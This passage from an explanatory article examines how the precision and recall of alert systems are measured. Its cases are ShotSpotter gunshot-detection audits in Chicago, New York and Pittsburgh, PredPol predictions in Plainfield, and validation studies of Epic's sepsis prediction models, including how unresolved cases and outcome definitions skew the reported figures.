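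The force announced an expansion without waiting for such a test. In January it had said it had no plans to extend the pilot, but after the court victory in April, the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* set out an expansion to the West End, London's main shopping and theatre district. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, observed in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the Croydon results appeared just as police and government were seeking support for wider use. The West End plan gives the Met another chance to measure the effect on crime, if it picks the comparison areas before switching on the cameras.

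## Deciding what counts as a confirmed outcome: gunshot detection

An officer who receives a facial recognition alert can usually learn within minutes whether it was right by stopping the person and checking their identity. A gunshot alert is harder to confirm because the sound is over before police set out. If they find an empty street, either someone fired a gun and left or nobody fired at all. The measured precision of the alerts therefore depends on how the operator counts searches that find nothing. For ShotSpotter, the gunshot detector researchers have studied most, different ways of counting have produced error rates from under 1% to about 90%.

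### From the sensor to the scene

SoundThinking, a Californian company called ShotSpotter until 2023, places acoustic sensors around a neighbourhood to pick up loud, sudden noises. Software classifies each noise and locates its source from the angle of the sound and the differences in when it reached each sensor. If the noise might be gunfire, a company employee listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and either alerts the police or dismisses the noise, ideally within 60 seconds. According to a company document that AP reported on, reviewers consider whether the pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree".

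The police then send officers to look for victims, witnesses, shell casings and bullet holes. The officers report a disposition, which is a code for how the incident ended. In New York in June 2023, an alert reached the police an average of 43 seconds after the noise. Dispatch took another 50 seconds, and the drive took three minutes.

These times come from the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. The auditors also learned that company reviewers dismiss most of the noises they hear, but the report does not include a number. The public funnel therefore starts at the second stage, with alerts. Outsiders can try to estimate precision from it, but they cannot calculate a false positive rate without the number of harmless noises.

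### Two audits

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General, a city watchdog, examined all 50,176 alerts that led dispatchers to send officers between January 2020 and May 2021.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| Non-criminal or miscellaneous code | 36,326 | 72.4% |
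| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The inspector general's headline figure of 9.1% is a share of all alerts. Excluding those with no recorded outcome raises it to 10.9%. Fox News (2021) confused the two, giving 9.1% as 4,556 out of 41,830, which is 10.9%. The higher figure may be fairer because it may exclude many duplicate alerts. Dispatchers had tagged up to 8,379 alerts as duplicates, and the inspector general's staff included them in the analysis. Many of these may be among the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, since the two totals are so close, but the published analysis does not show whether they are.

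The top row of the table is also an imperfect measure of whether anyone fired a gun. It includes more than 1,000 cases of illegal possession or use of a weapon, where officers may have found a gun that nobody had just fired. It leaves out 766 cases of criminal damage to vehicles and property, some of which could have been bullet holes. The largest code, covering 29,480 alerts, is "Other Police Service", which does not distinguish officers who found a teenager with firecrackers from officers who found nothing. Chicago could therefore record that an alert was right but had no clear way to record that one was wrong. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, said in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value".

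Unconfirmed alerts still had consequences. Officers documented 1,740 stops after 1,056 of the alerts, and recovered at least one gun after 152. The inspector general's staff also read 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop or frisk someone, so an unconfirmed alert can help to justify searching a person who had nothing to do with it. One of those ten stops led to an arrest.

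New York City's auditors first picked July 2022, when ShotSpotter had performed worst against its contract, and September 2022, the latest month available. Police had confirmed 20% of the July alerts and 17% of the September alerts as shootings. The auditors then added January to June 2023, when police confirmed between 8% and 13% of alerts each month. The Comptroller's press release for the audit, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), says alerts identified confirmed shootings 13% of the time. That figure is for June 2023 alone, and the auditors warn that their results cannot be projected to other months.

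June is the most useful month because the auditors divided its 940 alerts into three groups. Police confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 (5%) to be unfounded because the sound was something else, such as firecrackers, and could not decide about 771 (82%). Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each undecided alert and 20 minutes on each unfounded one, for a total of 427 hours.

The police's own records do not separate false alerts from unconfirmed ones. According to Brooklyn Defenders, a public defence organisation, the department labels each alert TRUE or FALSE, and FALSE means only "unconfirmed". Police had applied that label more than 62,000 times over several years. Anyone who read the data without knowing the definition would count all of those alerts as errors, although most are unresolved.

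### What an empty street proves

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the New York audit in an angry letter from its chief executive, Ralph Clark, who argued that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". Revolvers do not eject their casings, and casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay there. Shooters have good reason to pick up their casings, victims may flee, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The letter links to recordings of incidents that police never confirmed but that Clark considers obvious gunfire. The New York police made similar points. They added that most alerts lead to a complaint report and a follow-up by detectives, who may confirm a shooting later, but the department does not track how often they do.

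The objection is valid, but its strength depends on how often police find evidence of real shootings. The share of alerts that police confirm equals the precision multiplied by the share of real shootings at which they find evidence, assuming that they never confirm a shooting that did not happen. If 13% of alerts are confirmed and police find evidence at half of real shootings, precision is 26%. If they find it at a quarter, precision is 52%. For precision to be 97%, they would have to find evidence at only about 13% of real shootings. That rate would be very low, given that the department also accepts a 911 call, a witness or a video as evidence. It is possible, though, and nobody in the dispute has measured the actual rate.

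SoundThinking goes further in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, claiming that an alert "is, itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred". A recording is evidence, and an outside expert could assess it. But if an alert can confirm itself, every alert is correct by definition and the confirmation stage measures nothing, so confirmation has to come from something other than the judgement being tested.

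Some of the evidence that police accept is only partly independent. A 911 caller may have heard the same firework as the sensor, and a casing could be left over from an earlier shooting on the same corner, so even the 13% could be slightly too high.

The company also relies on the claim that residents report only a small share of gunfire. Clark cites a New York police estimate that 75% to 80% of shootings go unreported to 911, and the company's auditors cite a figure of 88% from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation. The Brookings study used ShotSpotter data, so it overstates how much gunfire goes unreported if some of those alerts were not gunfire. New York's figures for confirmed shootings are biased the other way, because a 911 call is one way to confirm that an alert was a shooting. Only 33 of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023 (27%) had no matching call.

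Another defence is that speed is valuable whatever the precision. New York police reached ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds, against 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about shots outdoors. The department rightly objects that the 911 figure is measured only from the call, so the true gap is wider. Even a minute or two can matter to someone who is bleeding. A better test of this defence would be to count the wounded people whom police found through an alert when nobody had called. SoundThinking cites 13 such victims in Pittsburgh over 2019 and 2020.

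SoundThinking's figures for Chicago are harder to interpret. In its reply to the inspector general, the company cited more than 800 additional gunshot victims in the 17 months of the study, but its web page *Gunshot Detection Technology* lists 400 victims found and aided in five years. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but neither is much use to a city council that doesn't know what those definitions are.

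### How the company arrives at 97%

SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It hired a consultancy to check these claims, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) explains the method. A police department that thinks the system made a mistake can report it to the company. The company reviews the report and decides whether there was an error. It recognises four kinds:

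- an alert when nobody fired a gun
- a shot that the sensors missed
- a shot that they picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed
- a location more than 25 metres out

The company counts every other alert as correct, including those where officers found nothing and wrote "unconfirmed". On this basis, the consultants calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, with 0.36% of alerts counted as false. The company's "false positive rate" is the share of alerts that are false, so in standard terms the company is claiming a precision above 99%.

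In New York in June 2023, police judged 5% of alerts unfounded, about fourteen times the national figure of 0.36%. Police in New York recorded the outcome of every alert, while the national figure includes only errors that departments chose to report and that remained after the company ruled on them. One month in one city might also be unusual.

The consultants considered that some departments might rarely report errors, so they removed those that reported least. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The lowest result, in Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), was 96.65%. However, the tests only compare departments with one another. If nearly all departments report few of the errors they see, removing the tenth that report least changes little. The 2023 audit also gives 270,367 alerts for 2022 but 276,132 for what is evidently the same year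 with some customers excluded, which is an impossible increase.

In an outside review of the company's claims, Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that customer error reports cannot replace rigorous testing. They point to the 45,620 Chicago alerts without evidence of a gun crime, few of which customers may have reported to the company as errors. But they overstate their case when they write that police found no evidence after any of these alerts, since 8,346 had no recorded outcome. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues more broadly that the company largely skipped the validation tests and error-rate studies expected of developers of forensic methods.

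### Publishing precision as a range

Critics of the system have often counted unconfirmed alerts as wrong, and the company counts them as right. An honest table would keep them in a column of their own. That requires three categories, with written rules for each:

- **Confirmed:** independent evidence shows that someone fired a gun, such as fresh casings, a wound or a video.
- **Refuted:** independent evidence shows another cause, such as a video of fireworks or a car that backfires in front of the officers.
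- **Unresolved:** everything else, including alerts for which nobody recorded an outcome.

Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, of which police confirm 130, refute 300 and leave 570 unresolved. If every unresolved alert was false, precision is 130 ÷ 1,000, or 13%. If every one was a real shot, it is (130 + 570) ÷ 1,000, or 70%. From the counts alone, we can conclude only that precision is between 13% and 70%. Dividing 130 by the 430 resolved alerts gives 30%, but this assumes that resolved alerts are typical of unresolved ones. They may not be, because police can easily identify fireworks that are still going off when they arrive, but not a single shot from a passing car.

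The width of the range always equals the unresolved share, here 57 percentage points. Real audits do no better.

| Alerts | Confirmed | Refuted | Unresolved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 13% | 30% | 57% | 13% to 70% |
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13% to 95% |
| Chicago, 2020–21 | 9% | no category | 91% | 9% to 100% |
| Pittsburgh, to 2025 | about 17% | 25% | about 58% | 17% to 75% |

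In the last row, which uses data from the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), every police report or arrest counts as a confirmation, which is generous. The controller's staff instead called 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 "productive", a category that includes alerts officers closed with "no report needed". They say the label does not mean the investigation was a good use of officers' time. SoundThinking now lists the study on its website among independent research in its favour, but TribLive reported that the controller's office found no significant change in gunshot injuries after the city adopted the system.

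The Pittsburgh study sorts 911 calls in the same way as ShotSpotter alerts, and other cities should do the same. Of the calls about gunfire, 14% led to a report and 24% were unfounded, almost the same as for ShotSpotter. This supports the company's argument that police seldom find evidence even when a person reports the gunfire. It does not show that either source is reliable, because people mistake fireworks for gunshots too.

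A city could narrow this range by reinvestigating a random sample of its unresolved alerts. In the invented example, detectives could take 100 of the 570, search again in daylight, collect private video and ask neighbours. Suppose they confirm 40, refute 40 and still cannot decide about 20. If the same shares hold for all 570, between 228 and 342 of the unresolved alerts were real. Precision is then between 36% and 47%, with a margin of about five points at each end because the 100 are only a sample. If detectives choose the most promising cases instead of sampling at random, the estimate will be too high.

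Outside experts could also listen to the recordings. The city would measure their error rate by mixing in recordings of known gunshots and fireworks without identifying them. It should also update each outcome after a fixed period, such as 90 days, to include evidence that detectives find later. Finally, it could measure how often officers find evidence at shootings caught on camera, which is the number missing from the argument about empty streets.

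Without such work, comparisons between systems mean little. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reports that police in San Jose, California, confirmed 50% of 123 alerts from a rival product made by Flock Safety. Flock's product may be more accurate than ShotSpotter, or San Jose's police may have searched harder or accepted weaker evidence. More recent evaluations have not solved this problem. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers the system's first 18 months in Fayetteville, North Carolina. The researchers' institute, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, notes that the data did not show whether officers had verified the reported gunshots at the scene.

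### Matching predictions to recorded crime in Plainfield

Success rates can sometimes be estimated within a narrow range. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was software that told police in Plainfield, New Jersey, where and when to expect certain crimes. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news site, compared 23,631 of its predictions from 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below 0.5%.

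Finding no crime was ambiguous in Plainfield too. If officers patrol the predicted place and nothing happens, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol scared the offender away. Sankin and Mattu avoided this problem by using only predictions for places that the police had not patrolled. Victims do not report every crime, so 0.5% is still a minimum, like New York's 13%. But underreporting hardly matters here, because for precision to reach even 5%, victims would have had to leave about eleven crimes unreported for each one they reported.

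The figure does not show whether the software was better than guesswork. Any given crime is rare in the small area and limited time that each prediction covered, so randomly chosen places might have matched even less often. A fair test of the method would include that comparison. Even if the software did beat chance, fewer than one useful prediction in 200 is discouraging for a police chief deciding where to send a patrol car.

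### A contract that counted only missed shootings

New York did hold SoundThinking to a performance target, with a financial penalty. From 2022 the company had to score at least 90% in each borough on this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The contract's measure resembles recall, but recall would count only real shootings in the numerator, whereas the contract counts every alert, confirmed or not. Unconfirmed alerts therefore improve the company's score, while a missed shooting lowers it only if the police learn of it another way, usually from a 911 call or a patrol.

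Under this formula, false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, all for fireworks, it would have scored 270 ÷ 300, or 90%, and met the target. There is no sign that the company did this. A stricter formula would count only confirmed alerts and confirmed misses. If police had confirmed 20% of the 105 alerts, the highest rate in the audit, the score would have been 21 ÷ 51, or 41%.

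The penalty for missing a borough's target in at least two months of a quarter was two weeks' fees for that borough, or about $23,000 for Manhattan. The company missed the Manhattan target in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. From January to June 2023 it met the target in all five boroughs, while police confirmed between 8% and 13% of its alerts. Clark's letter calls the contractual target "a 90% accuracy rate", and a council member who read only that phrase could easily think that nine in ten alerts were gunfire.

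The comptroller asked the police to publish the number of alerts, the share that officers confirmed, the known misses and the officer hours spent on unconfirmed alerts. The department neither agreed nor refused, but said that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. Cities have continued to make contract decisions without such figures. *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (WRGA, 2026) reports that the council renewed the contract by five votes to four in June 2026. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that Phoenix kept a different company's system in December.

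New York will soon publish one part of the funnel. In 2026, the city council unanimously passed a law that requires the police to disclose shootings in which nobody is hit (Parascandola, *New York Daily News*). They must publish a weekly list of the firearm discharges they have confirmed, typically from ballistic evidence or video, with the date, time, place and circumstances of each (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 935*, 2026). Residents will be able to count confirmed shots for the first time, but they will still need the number of alerts, and the number refuted, to work out how often ShotSpotter is right.

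## Finding missed cases and tracing alerts to results: medical triage

A police force could investigate every gunshot alert and still not know how many shootings the sensors missed. Any funnel that starts with flagged cases has this gap, so calculating recall requires a separate estimate of how many cases were missed.

Hospitals can count missed cases more easily than police can, because patients stay under observation after the software has scored them. The most studied condition is sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of hospitals run software that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis.

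### Estimating the number of missed cases

The simplest way to find missed cases is to wait for them to come to light. A patient whose sepsis the software missed usually gets worse, and staff then diagnose it. Over a longer period, a tumour that radiologists overlooked at breast screening may cause a lump before the next appointment. The operator has to follow unflagged people as carefully, and for as long, as flagged ones. Waiting still leaves out cases that are never discovered, such as a successful fraud, and it wrongly counts as missed any illness that began after the system scored the person.

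If missed cases do not surface by themselves, the operator can look for them in a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a system processes 100,000 cases and flags 1,000. Investigators pick 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged cases at random, examine each one thoroughly and find 5 that the system should have flagged. That is a rate of 0.5%, so the system probably missed about 0.005 × 99,000 = 495 cases.

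Another sample of the same size could easily have contained two or nine true cases instead of five. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. For 5 in 1,000, the exact interval is about 0.16% to 1.16%, or between 160 and 1,150 missed cases. If 600 of the system's 1,000 flags were right, the best estimate of recall is 600 ÷ (600 + 495), or 55%, but the sample is consistent with anything from 34% to 79%. Checking 4,000 cases and finding 20 would give the same estimate with a narrower range, 44% to 67%. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained no true cases, the system could have missed nearly 300, by the 3 ÷ n rule used for the railway cameras.

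Investigators can find more missed cases with the same effort by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be most common. They must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If they check one in ten patients just below the threshold and one in a hundred of those further below, each missed case they find counts as ten in the first group and a hundred in the second.

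The investigators' own errors can inflate the count of missed cases. If they wrongly judge one harmless case in 200 to be true, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five apparent misses even when the system missed none. The base-rate problem therefore applies to the audit too. A second, independent examination of the few apparent misses takes little work and removes most of these errors. The investigators should also work without seeing the system's scores, which could sway them.

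The operator can also insert known cases and count how many the system flags, as testers did with known faces in a trial for Essex Police. If it flags 170 of 200, recall for those cases is 85%. This method is quick even when the condition is rare, but real cases may be harder to spot than the inserted ones. A hospital can't insert real sepsis patients, but it can run old patient records through the software, provided those patients were correctly diagnosed at the time.

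### When the flag affects the evidence

Verification bias arises when flagged cases are more likely than unflagged ones to be checked against the true outcome. As a result, an operator's recall appears higher the less it looks for missed cases. Suppose the operator in the example investigates all 1,000 flags, confirms 600 and never samples the unflagged cases, but complaints reveal 50 missed cases. Recall then appears to be 600 ÷ 650, or 92%, when the sample would have put it at about 55%.

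The selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome, is harder to fix. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have committed an offence if released, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Further investigation can't settle either question because the defendant was never released and the loan was never made. In a hospital, an alert may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to stop sepsis from developing. The record then shows an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

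Sepsis is especially prone to both problems because researchers usually identify it by applying a rule to the electronic record. Under a common rule called Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if staff ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics, and the patient's organs deteriorated at around the same time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this rule leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. If the software also missed such a patient, the miss isn't counted and recall looks better than it was.

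An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the rule requires, so that a patient whose organs were already failing for some other reason counts as a correct prediction. This inflates measured precision, while successful early treatment lowers it, and the counts do not show which effect is larger. Hospitals can keep alerts from affecting treatment by recording the software's scores for a few months without showing them to staff, although the rule still depends on what doctors chose to order.

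### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and random guessing would score 0.5.

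In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on its own hospital's patients from 2018 and 2019. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The counts are more informative than the AUC. NHLBI, the American government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis and that the model missed 1,709 of these. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. The rest of the two-by-two table can be calculated from these counts by subtraction.

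| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Precision was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, and recall was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. A hospital that followed up only its alerts would have had only the top row, so it would have known that seven in eight alerts were false, but not that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The second row also shows that the absence of an alert offered patients little reassurance, since about 5.4% of those without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

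Some of the 843 correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received antibiotics by three hours after the sepsis began. A hospital would therefore have had to respond to 38 alerts (6,971 alerts divided by 183 patients) to find one patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

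This is a rough measure of how often an alert could have helped. Prompt antibiotics do not prove that the doctor had recognised sepsis, and the count cannot show whether an earlier warning would have changed treatment for the 183 patients. It still reflects what a hospital is paying for better than precision does. Any operator can produce a similar figure by recording what staff already knew when each alert arrived. Police, for example, could count how many gunshot alerts came before the first 911 call.

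Epic and the Michigan study defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, did not say that Epic had made an error in its analysis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained that the company had in effect trained its model to find the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed it. Sepsis that doctors overlooked was missing from the training data, although an alert would be most useful for those patients.

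### How the time window changes the result

Evaluating a sepsis alert requires deciding how soon sepsis must follow for the alert to count as correct. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Staff received alerts during 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point in 2,253 of those, a precision of 31%. Sepsis began within six hours after the alert, the period Epic recommends, in only 550, a precision of under 8%.

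For half of the patients with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The 31% therefore includes many alerts that came too late to predict sepsis, though they may still help if nobody has noticed that the patient is ill. The six-hour figure, by contrast, is too strict because it counts an alert that came ten hours early as false.

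The choice of window also affected recall. The Houston paper reports a six-hour recall of 14.7%, or 550 of 3,730 sepsis cases. This leaves out 1,703 sepsis patients who received alerts outside the six-hour window and are listed as "not sepsis" in the paper's six-hour table. Including them brings the total to 5,433 cases and lowers recall to 10%. The paper's section on timing reports that 1,126 patients, instead of 550, had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the higher count would double the precision to about 16%.

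Ostermayer and colleagues compared the real model with a simulated alert that fired at random, and more evaluations should do the same. The random alert had a specificity of 95.5%, slightly better than the model's 95.3%. Of the patients it left unflagged, 98% did not go on to have sepsis, about the same as for the model. Any alert that fires rarely for a rare condition will do well on these two measures. The random alert's precision was 0.4%, much worse than the model's, so the model did contain some information.

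Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, moved the end of the window instead. They calculated the same model's performance on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan using three sets of scores: all those up to discharge, those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and those from before any sign that staff had begun to test or treat for it. The table shows their results alongside those from Houston.

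| Hospital | What the calculation includes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Sepsis at any time in the visit | 31% | 41% |
| Houston | Sepsis within six hours after the alert | 8% | 10% |
| Michigan | All scores up to discharge | 16% | 79% |
| Michigan | Scores before sepsis | 8% | 38% |
| Michigan | Scores before sepsis and before treatment | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the Michigan hospitalisations, so a precision of 5% is no better than that of random alerts. The AUC before treatment was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The likely reason is that the model's inputs included doctors' orders. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score rose, and the model appeared to have predicted what the doctor already believed. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so this could have happened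 often.

Part of the fall occurs because the hospital has done fewer tests before treatment begins, which leaves any model with less data. But doctors have the same limited information at that point, and a warning would be most useful to them then.

These figures are also easy to misquote. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, states that the model "reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases", and that this fell to 63% and then 53% with earlier data. Those numbers look like Kamran and colleagues' AUCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.53, the last for scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. An AUC is not the share of patients identified. That share is the model's recall, which was 79% with all scores included and 38% when only scores from before sepsis counted.

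### The second version

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which Epic's sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. The objection is reasonable because Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can tune on their own past patients.

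Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters (individual hospital stays or emergency visits) at four American health systems, where it was already producing live alerts. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, so that recall was the same everywhere and the other figures could be compared.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
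|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case of sepsis in the next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better. At the same recall, the old one had a precision of 7% to 14% at these four systems. But the thresholds differ so much that a hospital in Michigan using Emory's threshold of 37 would miss far more than 40% of its cases. The researchers could also choose each threshold after seeing who had developed sepsis, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance from its own past data.

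The fourth row divides by a different unit. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one person can have dozens of high scores in a stay. Staff in Michigan would assess about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis, but they would see 69 high scores for each case that began within four hours. Hospitals can avoid many of the repeat alerts by silencing them for about eight hours, but precision stayed low when Wong and colleagues simulated this.

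The last row affects recall. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless results are available from a complete blood count, a routine lab test. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If we count them as missed, recall falls from 60% to 42% in Michigan and to between 48% and 54% elsewhere. An alert might not have helped people who were already so ill on arrival, but a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients the software will catch should still include them.

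Because the alerts were live, they may have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics, and so who counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues say this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They add, as partial reassurance, that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and that all four systems had already been using the older alerts.

A silent test, in which clinicians can't see the scores, avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran such a test of the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. They counted sepsis cases under three official definitions and found 5,832 under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for national statistics, and 2,366 under one based on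 Medicare's quality rules. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, precision was 11% under Sepsis-3, 6% under the CDC definition and 7% under the Medicare-based one. The patients and software were the same each time, so a hospital could nearly double its published precision by choosing a different definition.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of removing scores from after treatment had begun. The second version mostly kept its accuracy, unlike the first. The AUC fell noticeably in one comparison, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. So the newer model seems to detect something before doctors act. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the median warning time was 3.4 hours, and the model flagged 21% of all encounters.

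### Whether patients did better

You can't tell from funnel statistics alone whether a system is useful. If software flagged every sepsis patient and nobody else, but always a minute after the doctor had ordered antibiotics, its precision and recall would both be 100% and no patient would benefit. A system with poor funnel statistics may still be worth using. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert and there are 38 alerts for each late-treated patient, finding one such patient takes a little over three hours of nursing time. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile if it gave the patient a better chance of survival.

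Stage counts record what happened, but measuring an alert's effect also requires knowing what would have happened to the same patients without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group, as in the test proposed for Croydon, ideally by randomly assigning patients, wards or days to have the alert or not.

The first Epic model has had such a test at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Its researchers called the test a randomised quality improvement initiative, and alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department. The vendor's summary, given by the Epic executive in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, is that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour faster, had shorter stays and lived longer. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic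 Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* quotes Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, as saying that the pharmacists valued the warnings most, because they felt more involved in decisions about patients.

MetroHealth later took part in the four-system study, where the old model's precision was 14% at best. A tool with poor funnel statistics therefore seems to have sped up treatment when the hospital sent its alerts to people who had time to act on them. The same model may have achieved very little elsewhere. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to the October 2026 commentary. The two results are compatible, since one depends on what staff did with the alerts and the other on whether they looked at them.

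A randomised trial of a different system in Thailand also found faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the trial's alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% in the standard-care group. Only three of the eleven studies in the review measured any effect on care or patients. The other eight reported only how well a model predicted sepsis.

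Most evidence about deaths comes from weaker designs. The most common compares patients before and after a hospital introduces the alert. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) made this comparison at two children's emergency departments. Before the alert, 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 (4.7%) afterwards. The fall was small enough to be due to chance. Even if it was real, the alert may not have prevented any deaths. Sepsis diagnoses rose from 0.28% to 0.34% of visits over the same period, and if the alert prompted staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed children would fall even if the alert saved nobody.

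Dividing by all visits avoids this problem, because the alert could hardly have changed how many children came to the hospital. Sepsis deaths fell from 16.8 per 100,000 visits before the alert to 15.7 after it, a drop of 6%, whereas deaths per case fell by nearly a quarter. The study has stronger evidence that treatment became faster. Children received their first dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was borderline.

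The most favourable result for the first Epic model has a similar weakness. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. They warn that the study relied on billing codes to find sepsis patients, and that staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, a letter from an emergency physician, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Pooling studies reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't remove any bias that the before-and-after studies share. Kshatri sensibly recommends that hospitals judge an alert by whether treatment becomes faster without becoming excessive, and treat AUC as a preliminary measure.

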